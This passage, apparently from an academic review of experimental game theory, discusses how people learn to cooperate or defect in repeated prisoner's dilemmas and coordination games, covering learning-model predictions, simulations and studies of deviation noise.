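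Players also respond to chance events in their earlier games. In the pooled data, players whose last partner cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner. Players whose last game had lasted ten rounds longer were six points more likely to do so, although the length of one game does not help predict the length of the next. Most players in an earlier experiment could correctly state the expected number of rounds, so players may have been revising their estimate of the value of cooperation rather than their estimate of δ.

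This is roughly how learners near a tipping point should behave. Cooperation was an equilibrium in five treatments of the 2011 experiment. In two of them, the share of cooperators in the first game was below the tipping point, and cooperation declined. In the other three, the share was above the tipping point, and cooperation increased in two. In the third, with R = 48 and δ = 1/2, 57% cooperated at first, compared with a tipping point of 38%, but the average over all games was only 39%.

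A choice between TFT and ALLD is also a reasonable simplification of what people do. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that these two strategies account for 80% of the data from late in their sessions. WSLS, which is common among Q-learners and in some evolving populations, made up at most 2% in any treatment. In the survey, ALLD, GRIM and TFT together accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of 17 treatments. The estimates are less reliable for cooperators than for defectors, because GRIM, TFT and ALLC produce identical play until somebody defects.

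### A learning model that predicts new sessions

A model can fit one set of sessions well and still predict others badly, so Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, tested their model on sessions it had not been fitted to. Their data covered 161 sessions with 2,612 people. The model predicts a session from the payoffs, δ, and the number and lengths of the games, without using any data on how people played in that session.

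Players in the model learn only how to open a game. Let Δ be the amount by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold, and let e be a player's experience, which starts at zero. With the average estimates, a player opens with cooperation with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.268 − 1.291Δ − e)).

After each game, the model adds 0.182 times the player's total payoff in that game to e if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts it if the player opened with defection. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection is worth 0. In later rounds, all players follow the same fixed rule, cooperating with probability 99.5% after mutual cooperation, 1.2% after mutual defection and 35.5% if only one player cooperated.

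The model's payoff sensitivity, 0.182, is large enough for a single game to noticeably change a player's probability of cooperating. At Δ = 0, a player cooperates in the first game with probability 43%. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, this rises to 66%. If the player instead earns 3 by defecting while the other player cooperates and gets −2, and both then defect for four rounds, it falls to 31%. The payoffs and δ have a much weaker direct effect, since raising Δ from 0 to 0.3 only increases the initial probability from 43% to 53%. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder attribute about 88% of the predicted differences between treatments in the last game to learning.

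They compared the model with several machine-learning methods, which look for patterns in the data without assuming how people learn. The table converts the mean squared errors into typical errors, in percentage points of a session's average cooperation rate. For the second row, they estimated each method on four ranges of Δ and used it to predict the fifth. For the third, they used the first halves of some sessions to predict the second halves of others.

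| Prediction task | Same prediction for every session | Straight line in Δ | Best machine-learning method | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 22.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| New range of Δ | 29.7 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Second halves of sessions | 26.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 14.8 |

On new sessions, the model's lead over the best rival is not significant. The model is more useful for extrapolation. In the second row, it significantly beats every rival except support vector regression, where the difference narrowly misses significance, and in the third row its advantage is significant. Still, an error of 12 points is large when two treatments may differ by only 20.

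Making the model more complicated, by letting players learn how to respond in later rounds or by dividing them into two types, changed the typical error by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Models in which players choose among pure strategies such as TFT and ALLD did worse, with errors above 13 percentage points. Their worse performance supports the view that many people respond somewhat unpredictably after a mismatch, although Dal Bó and Fréchette point out in their survey that five pure strategies fit most observed games exactly.

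The model also explains why risk dominance matters. When Δ is negative, players who open with defection usually earn more than those who open with cooperation, so defection spreads. When Δ is above about 0.15, the reverse is true. In between, the two openings earn about the same, and cooperation stays near 50% throughout a session.

### Sessions longer than any laboratory has run

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 sessions of each of the six treatments in the 2011 experiment, with 10,000 repeated games per session. The ranges below contain the middle 90% of these sessions.

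| δ | R | Median cooperation, 14 players | Range, 14 players | Range, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 1% | 0–4% | 0–2% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 1% | 0–5% | 0–2% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 40% | 0–79% | 15–64% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 6% | 0–38% | 0–28% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 51% | 18–83% | 35–68% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 80% | 54–100% | 68–88% |

With R = 48 and δ = 1/2, groups of 14 people who all learn in the same way can end up with cooperation rates almost anywhere from 0% to 79%. The spread comes partly from chance in the early choices and pairings, and partly from the random lengths of the games. With 1,000 players, the range is still 24% to 60%, but it narrows to 44–49% if every game has its expected length. An experimenter who runs two or three sessions of this treatment could easily mistake chance for an effect of the design.

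These figures depend heavily on the model. Dal Bó and Fréchette had run similar simulations of up to 1,000 games, with players who form beliefs about how common TFT and ALLD are and make fewer random choices as they gain experience. With R = 48 and δ = 3/4, cooperation in their simulations reached practically 100%, compared with a median of 80% here. Both models fit the observed sessions about equally well, so we cannot yet tell from the data how much people would cooperate if the sessions went on longer.

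### Do players reach a stationary distribution?

Play probably doesn't reach a stationary distribution within a session. The median session in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data has 21 repeated games, and 90% of sessions have between 6 and 65. The standard deviation of cooperation rates between sessions of the same treatment grows from about 12 percentage points in the first halves to 14 in the second, whereas it would stay constant if sessions had already reached a stationary distribution. Cooperation is also still rising or falling at the end of many sessions.

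It is unclear whether people's learning has a stationary distribution that doesn't depend on how they start. In the model, payoffs add up and never fade. At Δ = 0, a player who has opened with cooperation ten times and earned 5 each time will do so again with a probability above 99.9%. The effects of early luck can therefore become permanent, as in ordinary fictitious play. If players gradually forgot old games, their habits could never become completely fixed, and groups' behaviour could keep changing. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried a version with forgetting, and its typical error was 12.0 points, compared with 11.7 without forgetting. The two versions are hard to tell apart in sessions of this length, although their long-run behaviour could be very different.

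The repeated-dilemma experiments test which way learning moves from an initial mix of cooperation and defection. They give much less evidence about how often a group that has settled on one would abandon it, which depends on the noise in people's choices.

### Do people avoid expensive mistakes?

Two experiments with coordination games measured this noise directly. Researchers in both counted a choice as a deviation if it was not the best reply to what others had done in the previous period. Under logit choice, deviations should become rarer as the payoff lost by deviating grows, but if mistakes are uniform, their frequency should not depend on that loss.

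In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had people play a coordination game on a network without knowing its shape or the other players' payoffs. Participants chose the best reply 96% of the time, and deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more. Deviation rates also varied with the payoffs players had recently received, in ways that suggest trial and error. Some people deviated more than others, but there was little sign that deviations came in clusters.

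Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion. They put 240 students in Hong Kong into groups of 20, who played for 200 periods. Every player chose a or b and earned more when more of the others chose the same. Type A players preferred everyone to choose a, and type B players preferred everyone to choose b. A group could settle on a, on b, or on a split in which each type chose its own favourite.

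These groups moved between equilibria, leaving a basin of attraction at least five times in every session and 27 times in the most volatile one. More than 92% of choices were best replies, and deviations became less common over time. The learning rule was therefore changing, so a Markov chain with fixed probabilities would not describe a whole session correctly.

Players who had just deviated from their best reply deviated again about half the time, while those who had just chosen a best reply deviated 3% to 4% of the time. Some participants said afterwards that they wanted to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome. In the first of the three games, when a was their best reply, type B players deviated 21% of the time and type A players 2% of the time. When people repeat their deviations, treating each one as independent would underestimate how often play escapes from an equilibrium.

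Lim and Neary found that people deviated less when the best reply paid more, but that the payoff from the deviation itself made no difference. Under logit choice, both payoffs should affect how often people deviate, but none of the 12 sessions showed both predicted effects. Lim and Neary concluded that their results are inconsistent with logit choice.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the design makes the two payoffs hard to separate. When more people choose a, the payoff from a rises and the payoff from b falls. In the first game, a type A player earns 0.30 from choosing a when ten of the 19 others do, and loses 0.10 by deviating. When 18 others choose a, the player earns 0.54 and loses 0.52 by deviating. For this player, the more a best reply pays, the more the player always loses by deviating from it. The same problem affects the comparison between types. When everyone chooses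 a, type B players earn 0.33 and type A players 0.57, and each would lose all of it by deviating alone. Type B players might deviate more because they are dissatisfied, because they want to bring about the outcome they prefer or because they lose less by deviating.

Neither experiment supports the assumption that mistakes are uniform. Mäs and Nax's results favour logit choice or something close to it, with some trial and error added. Lim and Neary's results fit better with the idea that people experiment when they earn little, as in Bergin and Lipman's example and Jindani's model. The difference matters because, when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, logit choice favours defection, while experimentation by dissatisfied players can favour cooperation.

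In laboratory experiments on repeated dilemmas of this kind, people learn to defect, as the deviation losses suggest they would. These experiments don't rule out that dissatisfied players would eventually restore cooperation, because a session of a few dozen games leaves little time for that.

### When the setting changes

People sometimes coordinate on an outcome that is better for everyone but not risk-dominant. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players reached such an equilibrium, the one with the highest payoffs, and their reactions to deviations did not push the group towards the safer one. These players met repeatedly in a one-shot coordination game, whereas players in the standard dilemma experiments have to rebuild cooperation with each new partner.

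Communication may also shift the threshold for cooperation. Andres studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players can communicate before choosing their strategies, and derived a critical discount factor that differs from both the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds. When payoff changes led to different predictions from the three thresholds, cooperation in the laboratory changed as the new one predicts. The usual basin measure may therefore predict cooperation poorly when partners can make agreements, even unenforceable ones.

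Best reply only approximates how people choose. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants did not simply choose the best reply to their neighbours' last actions. Simulations had predicted that tightly knit networks would reach the efficient outcome more often than random ones, but the experiment found no such difference. The simulations matched the laboratory results once they used the rule that participants actually followed. Some of what other experiments count as noise may also be a systematic response that the researchers' rule leaves out.

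A person's sensitivity to payoffs (β) may depend on the setting. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) varied the range of games that people faced. Participants coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range, as they should if people use limited attention to distinguish the payoffs they expect to see. Imprecise perception of payoffs could account for nearly half of the variability in behaviour. The same person could therefore have a higher β in a familiar, stable setting than in one where payoffs vary widely. Payoffs never change in most repeated-dilemma sessions, so estimates from them may overstate how sharply people would respond in more variable settings.
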